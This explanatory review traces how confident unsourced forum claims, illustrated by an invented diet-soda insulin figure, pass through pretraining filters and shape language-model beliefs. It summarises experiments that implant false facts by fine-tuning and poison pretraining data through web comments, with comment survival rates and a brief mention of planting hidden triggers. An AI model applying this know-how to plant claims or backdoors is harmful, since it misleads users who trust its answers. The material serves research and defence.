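# How confident unsourced claims in web text shape language model beliefs on contested science

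## What does it mean for a model to learn a belief from web text?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers fit the program to a very large collection of writing, much of it copied from the public web, and then train it further to answer questions. The web contains careful scientific writing as well as forum posts and comments in which people state things they have no evidence for. Some of these statements are confident unsourced claims, which are factual assertions with no hedging and no source a reader could check. Several lines of research, from controlled training experiments to the psychology of misinformation, now bear on whether such claims change a model's output about science and whether later corrections undo the change.

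Suppose researchers disagree about whether diet soda affects insulin, the hormone that regulates blood sugar. In this invented example, a user on a health forum writes, without giving a source, that two cans a day raise fasting insulin by 23 percent. Other users repeat the figure in other threads, and one of them puts it into a list of diet tips that several small websites copy. Eight months later, someone in the first thread asks for the study. The original poster replies that there is no study and that they made up the number to win an argument, but none of the copies includes this correction. A correction here means later text in which someone says a claim is false, withdraws it, or states the true fact in its place.

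### From the post to the answer

Suppose next that an AI company's crawler, a program that downloads web pages, collects these threads for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For every prediction the training procedure computes a loss:

loss = −log P(next token | preceding tokens)

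The loss is close to zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over the whole corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a model that approximates the distribution of its training text.

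The training loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that in ten passages someone asks how much diet soda raises fasting insulin. Six replies are "23 percent", three are "researchers disagree", and one is some other figure. If each reply is a single token, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90. A model that favours the accurate reply, "researchers disagree", with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.68. Training pushes towards the first model because it better predicts what people write.

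A model's prediction depends on all the preceding text. "23 percent" may be the likely continuation after a username and some forum slang, but very unlikely after the opening of a medical review. A model could therefore have low loss on a false forum post whether or not it would give the figure to a user who asks a plain question.

A false answer also doesn't prove that the model learned it from a false post. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as one cause of error, since base models (models after pretraining alone) can reproduce mistakes in their training text. But their main result applies even when that text contains no mistakes. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to invent answers for at least 20 percent of birthdays. A model that answers "31 percent" to the soda question may likewise have produced a plausible percentage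 that it never read.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with all of their training data. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare them for long documents. If 200 posts of 50 tokens each stated the soda claim, its dose, the amount of training text that states it, would be 10,000 tokens, or fewer than two in every billion.

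Instruction tuning comes next and turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model trains on requests paired with good answers, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the objective as making the tokens of the response likely given the request. Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. Few if any of these examples would mention diet soda, but they change the setting in which the model might repeat the stored figure. The user's question comes without usernames or a thread, and the model replies in an assistant's even tone. Kalai and colleagues note that this later training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. An obscure figure from one forum is neither of these, so this training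 may not correct it. They also argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them encourage guessing.

### Stored in training, or read on the spot

The soda figure can also reach an answer through a web search. Many chat products use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question and place the pages they find in the prompt, the text the model reads before it replies. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls what the weights hold parametric knowledge and what the prompt supplies contextual knowledge. The two can conflict, and the weights can also hold conflicting versions of one fact when the training texts disagree. If the forum deletes the thread, searches will eventually stop finding it, but a model that has already trained on it keeps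 the same weights.

Experiments that put a false statement in the prompt reveal little about what training stored. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions such as "who directed this film?" and placed one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent, and models kept their own answers more often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Telling the models to rely on their own knowledge cut the rate further, to between 6 and 71 percent depending on the model. The questions covered stable facts about creative works, so the percentages may not apply to health claims, but the large changes show how much the results depend on how a researcher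 sets up the conversation.

The wording of a model's answers can also show where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, false facts in its prompt. When the ordinary model's answers agreed with a false fact, they almost always cited the prompt as the source. On simple questions, they presented the fact as the model's own knowledge only 9 percent of the time.

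### How researchers measure a model's belief

"Model belief" here means a stable tendency to prefer, state and use a claim. It implies nothing about inner experience. Some philosophers require more than behaviour to call something a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that a state inside the model must meet, and allows that models may have no such state.

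Experiments can partly settle whether the shorthand is useful. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases, in three domains that included screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tested whether a single hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This matters because many training experiments use small models, whose answer to one prompt is a poor guide to their answer to another.

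The measure that takes the least work compares the probabilities of a true and a false completion. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Suppose every word is one token, and a model assigns the false answer "23 percent" 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 and the true answer "researchers still disagree" 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.17. The false answer scores higher only because it is shorter, since every extra token lowers the product. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes the usual remedies, such as dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length. Averaged per token (as a geometric mean), the true answer scores 0.55 and the false one 0.42. Two phrasings with the same meaning can also receive different scores, as *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out, because rarer words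 are less probable whatever they assert.

Even a clean comparison does not reveal what the model will write. Suppose it assigns these probabilities to complete answers:

| Answer to "How much does diet soda raise fasting insulin?" | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers disagree | 0.40 |
| 23 percent | 0.35 |
| 10 percent | 0.15 |
| 5 percent | 0.10 |

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. Here the true answer scores higher than all three wrong answers, so the model gets a perfect score. Yet if it draws its answers at random according to these probabilities, as chat systems commonly do, 60 percent of its replies will be false, and about 350 users in every thousand will read the forum's invented number. Always choosing the most likely next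 token would fix this case, but it would fail if the 0.40 were split between "researchers disagree" at 0.22 and "nobody knows" at 0.18. The most likely first token would then be "23", and every user would get the false figure.

Gekhman and colleagues found a wide gap of this type. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models, and trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the models' internal activations. Judged by that classifier, the models held on average 40 percent more knowledge than their output probabilities showed. For 9 percent of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can represent the past, reports the same split between recognising and producing correct answers. Reasoning models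 in that study rejected their own wrong answers when those answers appeared beside the true one.

Free answers are therefore better evidence of what users will read. Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that models can often pick the right option without seeing the question, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) demonstrates. The alternative is to let the model answer freely and have a second model judge the reply against a reference answer.

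Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) used both formats in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They loosely defined belief as behaving consistently with a claim across many contexts, and measured it with two multiple-choice tests, graded open-ended answers, and a test in which the model read a true and a false account and reasoned about which was right. The measures sometimes gave different results. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem, but identified the true law when shown both accounts.

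Results like that prompted a broader test in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which defines belief depth by three properties. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. For the soda figure, a tester could ask for a meal plan for someone with high insulin, or for a rough estimate of what a town's soda drinking costs its clinics. Robustness is whether the claim survives challenge. The testers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The third property is whether the model represents the claim internally the way it represents true statements. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true from false statements of general knowledge by the model's activations, and then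 checked how it classified the implanted claim. A model that merely repeats a claim on request might pass a direct question and fail most of these tests. How deeply a model believes an implanted claim depends heavily on how plausible the claim is and how much the model is trained on it.

### Planting a claim on purpose

Nobody can rerun the pretraining of a commercial model with and without one forum thread. Researchers instead take a finished model and plant a claim in it by synthetic document fine-tuning: training on many generated documents that all treat the claim as true. Wang and colleagues set out the procedure, and Slocum and colleagues adapted it:

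1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences. For the soda figure it might describe a trial, its sample and the dietary advice that followed.
2. A language model proposes types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbook chapters or academic papers, and then specific ideas within each type.
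3. The language model writes the documents, criticises them and revises them for realism and consistency.
4. The researchers mix the documents with ordinary web text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of each; without the web text, and a short tag at the head of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
5. The model trains on the mixture with the next-token loss of pretraining, although it has already been through instruction tuning.

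The method gives researchers control over what a model reads, but it makes the training less realistic. Half the documents in that mixture assert the claim, whereas the soda thread accounts for fewer than two tokens in a billion. The documents support one another in detail, and nobody in them asks for the study. The training also comes last, so no later stage can dilute it. Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained in this way on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. A positive result therefore shows that text can implant a claim under favourable conditions, but not how often the web supplies those conditions.

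### Three ways for science to be contested

"Contested science" covers three situations that call for different answers from a model. In the first, experts disagree, as they do about diet soda in the invented example. The model should describe the disagreement and not state either side as established. In the second, experts have settled a question that the public still disputes, such as whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Vaccines do not cause autism, and a model misleads its user if it affirms the link or reports an even debate. In the third, the problem is where a finding came from, because someone invented the result or a journal retracted the paper. A model should not offer such a finding as evidence for anything.

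Beliefs are harder to measure on open disputes than on settled questions. Most of the tests above compare a true statement with a false one, which works for settled questions and fabricated findings. In an open dispute, the judge has to grade how well an answer conveys uncertainty. Models may also treat disputed facts differently from settled ones. Augenstein's group sorted facts into static ones, ones that change over time, and ones that depend on viewpoint, and found that text in the prompt swayed models more easily on static facts than on the others. If that holds for science, a correction found by retrieval could have the least effect where a model's training texts disagreed most.

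The soda thread combines two of these situations, since whether diet soda affects insulin is an open question and the figure is fabricated. The poster's admission discredits the figure but doesn't settle the question. A model that took the admission as evidence that diet soda has no effect on insulin would be replacing one unsupported claim with another.

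## Do forum posts and comments reach the training data and affect the model?

Before a model can train on the soda thread, a crawler has to download it and it has to pass several layers of filtering software. Most web pages are removed at one of these layers. Commercial developers publish little about their filtering, so the clearest account comes from the documentation of open models such as Olmo 3.

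### From web page to corpus

Most training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive grows by three to five billion pages a month and leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media. It can include public forums and blog comments, but not private Facebook groups.

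For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents that Common Crawl had collected by the end of 2024. A program extracted the running text from each page, leaving out menus, code and layout. Simple rules then removed pages that were too short or too long, contained too many symbols, repeated themselves, came from blocked addresses or were not in English. These rules eliminated about 85 percent of the documents and left 38.8 billion. The length rule alone eliminated about 40 percent.

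The next step was deduplication. Deleting exact copies reduced the collection to 12.8 billion documents. The software then looked for near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, it deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. These steps reduce the repetition of copied pages far more than the repetition of retold claims. If several websites had copied the whole page of diet tips, deduplication would remove most of the copies, but it would leave in place a one-sentence figure that twenty people had worked into twenty different posts.

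Finally, a classifier scored the remaining pages for quality. The team sorted pages by topic, discarded the lowest-scoring 40 percent within each topic, and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. Depending on its score, a page with the soda figure could be removed from the corpus or appear in it seven times.

### What a quality filter measures

The classifier's positive training examples were mostly conversations with chatbots, along with answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. Its negative examples were a sample of ordinary web text. The labels recorded where a text came from, not whether it was true. A fluent explanation of why soda raises insulin by 23 percent resembles the positive examples even if no one measured the figure.

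*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this classifier on a simulated page with a comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page passed, with a score about 300 times the threshold for its topic. Because the classifier scores whole pages, a well-written article can raise the score of a page that has a short false comment under it.

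Other filters come closer to judging a page's substance. The FineWeb-Edu filter, for example, predicts how educational a large language model would rate the page. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that scoring documents one by one may catch factual errors that sorting by topic and format misses. But an invented percentage would still be hard to catch, because a rater that sees only the page has nothing to check it against.

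### When the correction is in the same thread

If a whole thread fits on one web page, the claim and the later admission end up in the same training document. The loss on "23 percent" depends only on the text above it, so the admission does not change how the model trains on the claim. The model also learns to predict "I made that up" after a thread like this one. If the admission is on a separate page, the model may train on it without the figure it refers to in context.

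The date of the crawl matters too. If Common Crawl saved the thread both before and after the admission, and the two versions are similar enough to count as near-copies, deduplication should keep the later one. But Ettinger and colleagues searched for near-copies separately within each of 32 portions of the corpus, so two versions in different portions would both stay. The model would then be trained on the claim twice and the correction once.

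The way developers format forum text can also separate a claim from its correction. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, 80 billion of which came from 378 million Reddit posts. Its developers trained small models on three arrangements of these posts: every post and comment as its own document, the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, and the whole thread together. They chose the first because it gave the best benchmark results, so a claim and a reply correcting it ended up in separate documents.

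The developers also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters or with fewer than three votes, and noted that replies deep in a thread tend to score low. These filters would almost certainly remove a one-line admission at the bottom of an eight-month-old thread. The claim itself could survive only as part of a longer post, so the filters favour a user who adds several paragraphs of explanation around the figure. The poster would have done better to delete the claim than to correct it, because the developers discarded posts that users had deleted.

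### How much forum text corpora contain

Wettig and colleagues built a classifier that sorts web pages by format and ran it on 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. They then measured how the mix of formats changed under two widely used quality filters, one from FineWeb-Edu and the other from DCLM, a project that compares ways of selecting training data.

| Format | Cleaned crawl | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
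|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Forums of both types made up 9.1 percent of the crawl, over three times the share of academic writing. One filter reduced this to 5.6 percent and the other raised it to 15 percent. Ettinger and colleagues modelled their classifier on DCLM's, which was trained partly on Reddit's Explain Like I'm Five, so forum text probably scored well in Olmo 3 too. The share of user comments is higher than the table shows, because each page gets a single label for its main format. A news article with twenty comments may count as a news article.

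Reddit text also entered Olmo 3 through a dataset called Reddit To Flashcards, which made up 5.9 percent of the 100 billion tokens of selected material used after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues picked Reddit forums with academic content and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their replies as multiple-choice questions. An unsourced reply can therefore become the correct answer to a quiz question, with no username or objection beside it. In a trial run, the flashcards raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by three points, which helps explain why developers want forum text.

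Outsiders know much less about the forum text that AI companies buy. Reddit licenses data to Google and OpenAI, and the revenue category that includes these deals brought in $39 million in the first quarter, according to The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%* (2026). Reddit announced no new deals with its next results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit plans to close its older public data interface in March 2027 but keep existing agreements. Paying partners may therefore soon hold text that open projects can no longer collect. It is unclear how many tokens the partners train on or whether they receive later corrections and deletions.

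### Following a comment through the filters

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a new comment on a web page would enter a training corpus. They were concerned with propaganda, where someone deliberately spreads a claim across many sites, but the same software also processes sincere, mistaken comments.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4 percent. To avoid posting on real sites, they worked on stored copies of these pages and replaced existing comments with short question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words. They then applied the extraction program and filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Extraction captured 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters. For 100,000 crawled pages, the stages multiply out as follows:

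| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is 0.13 percent of crawled pages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent. Much of the loss at the language filter probably comes from pages in other languages, so a comment on an English page should be more likely to survive. Of the comments people had written on these pages, 7.2 percent survived the filters, a slightly higher rate than for the test comments. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots, because Common Crawl saves a page before the browser loads the advertisements.

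The 3.4 percent figure is less certain than it looks. An appendix gives a count of 372,883 pages with comments, more than twice the number of pages in the main sample, so the two counts must come from different scans.

Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to pretrain Olmo 3. By that comparison, comments would offer a way into about twice as many documents as Wikipedia does. However, the 0.13 percent figure for comments is a share of pages before filtering, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of documents after most of the filtering. If pages with comments pass the filters as often as other pages do, about 2.4 percent of the web pages in the finished corpus would contain a captured comment (3.4 percent × 71.9 percent), and the comparison would understate the reach of comments.

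Any single claim reaches far fewer pages. A comment already on a crawled page has about a 4 percent chance of entering the corpus (71.9 percent × 5.5 percent). If 200 such comments stated the soda figure, about eight would enter the corpus.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase 300 pages in the style of Wikipedia. The claim in the comment survived on 65.3 percent of the pages, while strings of random characters almost never survived. Such rewriting can keep a forum post's claim but remove the signs that it came from a forum.

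### What the added text did to small models

A claim can be in the corpus and still have no effect on the model. To test for an effect, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The training data combined web text from Dolma 3 with invented exchanges that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each rivalry, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. The invented exchanges made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of all training tokens.

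For each test question, the researchers compared the probability of an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. Models pretrained without the added text gave the answer favouring the promoted company the higher probability 52 to 55 percent of the time, close to chance. The researchers then instruction-tuned every model on chat and safety examples that contained none of the added text, and repeated the measurement. The table shows the increase in this rate, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without the added text.

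| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

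Every pretrained model shifted towards the promoted company at every dose. At the highest dose, the shift was about 20 points regardless of model size. At the lowest dose, it grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The researchers trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage, the largest model's training data contained 20 times as much promotional text as the smallest's. The larger shift therefore does not mean that each document sways a larger model more.

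Instruction tuning removed most of the shift, and it removed a greater share in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40 percent of its shift and the largest kept 14 percent. The remaining shift in the two largest models may be noise. It is one to three points, measured on 20 questions per rivalry, and in the 709-million-parameter model the highest dose left a smaller shift than the lowest.

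The exchanges behind these figures carried "User" and "Assistant" labels, like a chatbot transcript. Graf and colleagues repeated the highest dose without labels, which is closer to how people write comments. Pretraining still shifted the largest model by 18.2 points, but after tuning the difference was −0.3. Tuning may have erased the preference, or the model may still have it but show it only after text that looks like a comment thread. The researchers questioned the tuned models only in a chat format, so their results fit both explanations.

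Brand comparisons also differ from contested science. The models started with almost no preference, so the added text had little to overcome, whereas a claim that vaccines cause autism would compete with a lot of text that denies it. The vaccine rivalry comes closest to a scientific question. One of its answers says that studies show milder reactions to Pfizer's vaccine than to Moderna's, but names no study. However, the published results average the three rivalries together and compare probabilities rather than written answers.

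The experiments also differ from real pretraining in scale. The largest model tested has less than a fifth of the parameters of the smallest Olmo 3 model, and even the lowest dose is about 6,000 times what 200 short soda posts would contribute to Olmo 3's pretraining. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, but a trigger phrase has no competing text, unlike most ordinary factual claims. Their estimate of how many comments get through is also limited because it covers one pipeline, and AI companies run their own crawlers and filters.

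### Filtering comments separately

The filters in this pipeline treat a page as one block of text. Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software should recognise comments and either remove them or judge them by separate standards for quality and age. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and flag text that visitors added in between. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post, and moderate repetitive comments.

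The researchers did not test these remedies, and most of them are better suited to stopping organised campaigns than individual errors. The person who invented the soda figure may have had an account, posted it once and written like everyone else on the forum. Removing all comments would keep that post out, but it would also remove the explanations that developers deliberately collect from forums and the replies in which readers correct a false article.

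## Does a confident or scholarly tone make a model learn a claim more readily?

The person who invented the soda figure stated it without hedging, in casual language, and named no source. A medical researcher would have phrased the same claim differently, and the phrasing might affect how readily a model learns it. The words "credibility" and "authority", which people often use to describe a text, cover at least four separate cues.

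| Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Diet soda might raise insulin by 23 percent | Diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent |
| Formal style | lol two cans a day and your insulin's up 23 percent | Two cans a day raise insulin by 23 percent |
| Named source | Diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent | According to doctors at a teaching hospital, diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent |
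| Technical vocabulary | Diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent | Non-nutritive sweeteners elevate fasting serum insulin by 23 percent |

Scholarly text usually has a formal style, technical vocabulary and named sources, but scientists also hedge more than forum users do. The soda post is more confident and less formal than a journal article, so an experiment that only compared the two could not show which cue mattered. Training experiments offer the most evidence on formal style and named sources, a little on technical vocabulary, and almost none on confident wording.

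### Conflicting facts in two styles

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on style. They invented 1,000 people, so that the model's earlier training could not have covered them, and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. They then made up a second set of facts that contradicted the first on every point. For each person, five biographies in one style, such as newspaper writing, contained the first set, and five in another, such as social media posts, contained the second. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on all the biographies, going through the data five times.

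To see which version the model had learned better, they gave it pairs of short, plain sentences, such as two that named different birthplaces for the same person, and compared the probabilities. The preference score for style A over style B is a percentage:

preference score = 100 × (pairs in which the fact from style A is more probable) ÷ (all pairs)

A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 would mean that the model always favoured the version it had read in style A.

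| Style A over style B | Average | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Field of study | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 55.0 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
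| Good over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 |

The model favoured both formal styles over social media, and good spelling over bad, but the effect is modest. The model still gave the social media version the higher probability in 39 percent of comparisons with a newspaper. Birth dates account for much of the difference. Without them, the average preference for the newspaper over social media falls from 60.7 to 56.5 percent, and for the scientific report from 59.1 to 55.0 percent.

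Resemblance to the test sentences does not explain why the model favoured the newspaper style over the novel style overall. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the newspaper's average score over the novel barely changed, from 63.9 to 64.8. Scores for individual types of fact changed much more, falling from 80.1 to 57.0 for birth dates and rising from 63.7 to 83.5 for fields of study. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a general lean towards formal text, but it doesn't reliably show how much style would matter for any one type of fact, such as a percentage.

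Other models showed the same preference. Pythia-6.9B, from a family of open models that differ mainly in size, scored 77.3 for newspapers over social media, and two Chinese models trained on translated biographies scored 57.2 and 60.1. Within the Pythia family, larger models preferred newspapers more strongly. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so style could matter more for them, but the experiment didn't test models that large.

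These biographies do not test confident wording, since the examples that Li and colleagues print all state their facts flatly, whatever the style. If a model learns less from the soda post than from a newspaper, the reason in this experiment would be the post's casual language, not its confidence.

### Formality as a sign of agreement

To explain why a language model would favour a newspaper, Li and colleagues suggest that it learns during pretraining which features of a text go with information that agrees with the rest of the data. Two newspapers that report the same event mostly give the same details, while the details in a novel usually match nothing else. On this account, formality affects learning only because formal texts have tended to agree with other texts.

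The researchers tested the idea with a feature the model could not have encountered before. They began each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, and divided the newspapers into groups A and B, which always contradicted each other. For some of the people, they added neutral biographies that supported one version or the other, in ratios from 5:5 to 9:1 in favour of group A. For the rest, there were only the two conflicting biographies.

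For people with no extra evidence, the preference score stayed near 50 when support was even and rose as support shifted towards group A. The model had evidently applied group A's record to people it had no other information about. It did so even when every biography cited the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000.

Li and colleagues then tried to undo the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels. Adding equal support for both styles brought the score to about 50. When the neutral biographies agreed with the novels by 9:1, the model instead favoured facts it had read in the style of a novel. Agreement with other text can therefore override style during fine-tuning, but the team lacked the resources to repeat the experiment in pretraining, so it remains unclear whether agreement created the original preference.

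If the hypothesis is right, an informal style gives a model little protection against false claims. Journal articles rarely give a single figure for diet soda's effect on insulin, so on this point the forum posts might agree mainly with one another. Their informality would then no longer make the model less likely to learn what they claim.

The position of the source matters too. When the researchers moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal activations no longer separated group A from group B. A source that appears after a fact, like an admission further down a thread, comes too late to affect how the model predicts that fact. Many articles and posts put their references at the end.

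### Learning which source is reliable

A model can also learn to weigh sources by a meaningless label. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia-2.8B and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random string, so "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Short definitions linked each string to the person, and each definition began with a tag that was also a random string.

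1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Definitions with one tag, the reliable one, always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other, the unreliable one, never did.
2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings. Equal shares of them had the reliable tag, the unreliable tag and an unfamiliar tag that served as a comparison. There were no questions, so only the tag hinted at which definitions to believe.
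3. The researchers then asked questions about the new strings.

The model's answers matched the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

In one variation, the tags were right most of the time but not always. The model then learned some false definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though questions and answers in the first stage showed which definitions were true. At least under these conditions, a source's good record can make a model learn its false claims more readily.

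The team also looked for the mechanism. Each training example pushes the model's weights in a direction called its gradient. After the first stage, the gradient of a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the gradients of the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers that depended on it. The model probably does not store the tag with the fact and use it when answering, because simple classifiers could not recover the tag from the model's activations in the standard set-up. If models learn from web text in the same way, a claim's source affects how strongly they learn it during training, but they cannot later discount the soda figure for having come from a forum.

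One exception was the direct question about names, where definitions with the unfamiliar tag did better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and it disappeared when they merged the two stages. The effect also weakened as the number of examples per weight update grew, although the model learned less overall in those runs.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used a set-up closer to ordinary reading. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and asked it about the remaining 20.

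| How often the other descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In 92 percent of disputes, the model gave the answer of the outlet that was right three quarters of the time. That share would have been lower if the model had divided its answers in proportion to each outlet's record. The test covered only whether the model could recall a description. Early attempts to test whether it would also act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

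In both experiments, the source came first in every statement, appeared repeatedly, and had a record that could be checked against a small set of data. Few forum users meet these conditions. The person who invented the soda figure may have posted under that name a dozen times, about things no other text mentions.

### When famous names made no difference

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in synthetic document fine-tuning and mostly did not find one. They had Claude edit their finished documents, which all supported a chosen false claim, into four versions. The first replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known ones, the second used believable but fictional names, the third removed affiliations and other marks of credibility, and the fourth replaced technical terms with everyday language.

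The three versions that differed only in names gave the same results. Everyday language lowered belief on some tests, most of all on the one where the model reads a true and a false account and chooses between them. Those accounts contain a lot of technical language, so a model trained on technical documents may have done better because the words were familiar. Slocum and colleagues add that the everyday-language edit was less precise than swapping names and often left the documents more generic. The result is therefore only weak evidence that technical vocabulary helps.

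The simplest explanation for the difference from the earlier experiments is that the biographies and invented news outlets always came in contradictory pairs, so a small cue could decide which version the model favored. In synthetic document fine-tuning, all the documents agree, so there is no competing claim for a famous name to outweigh.

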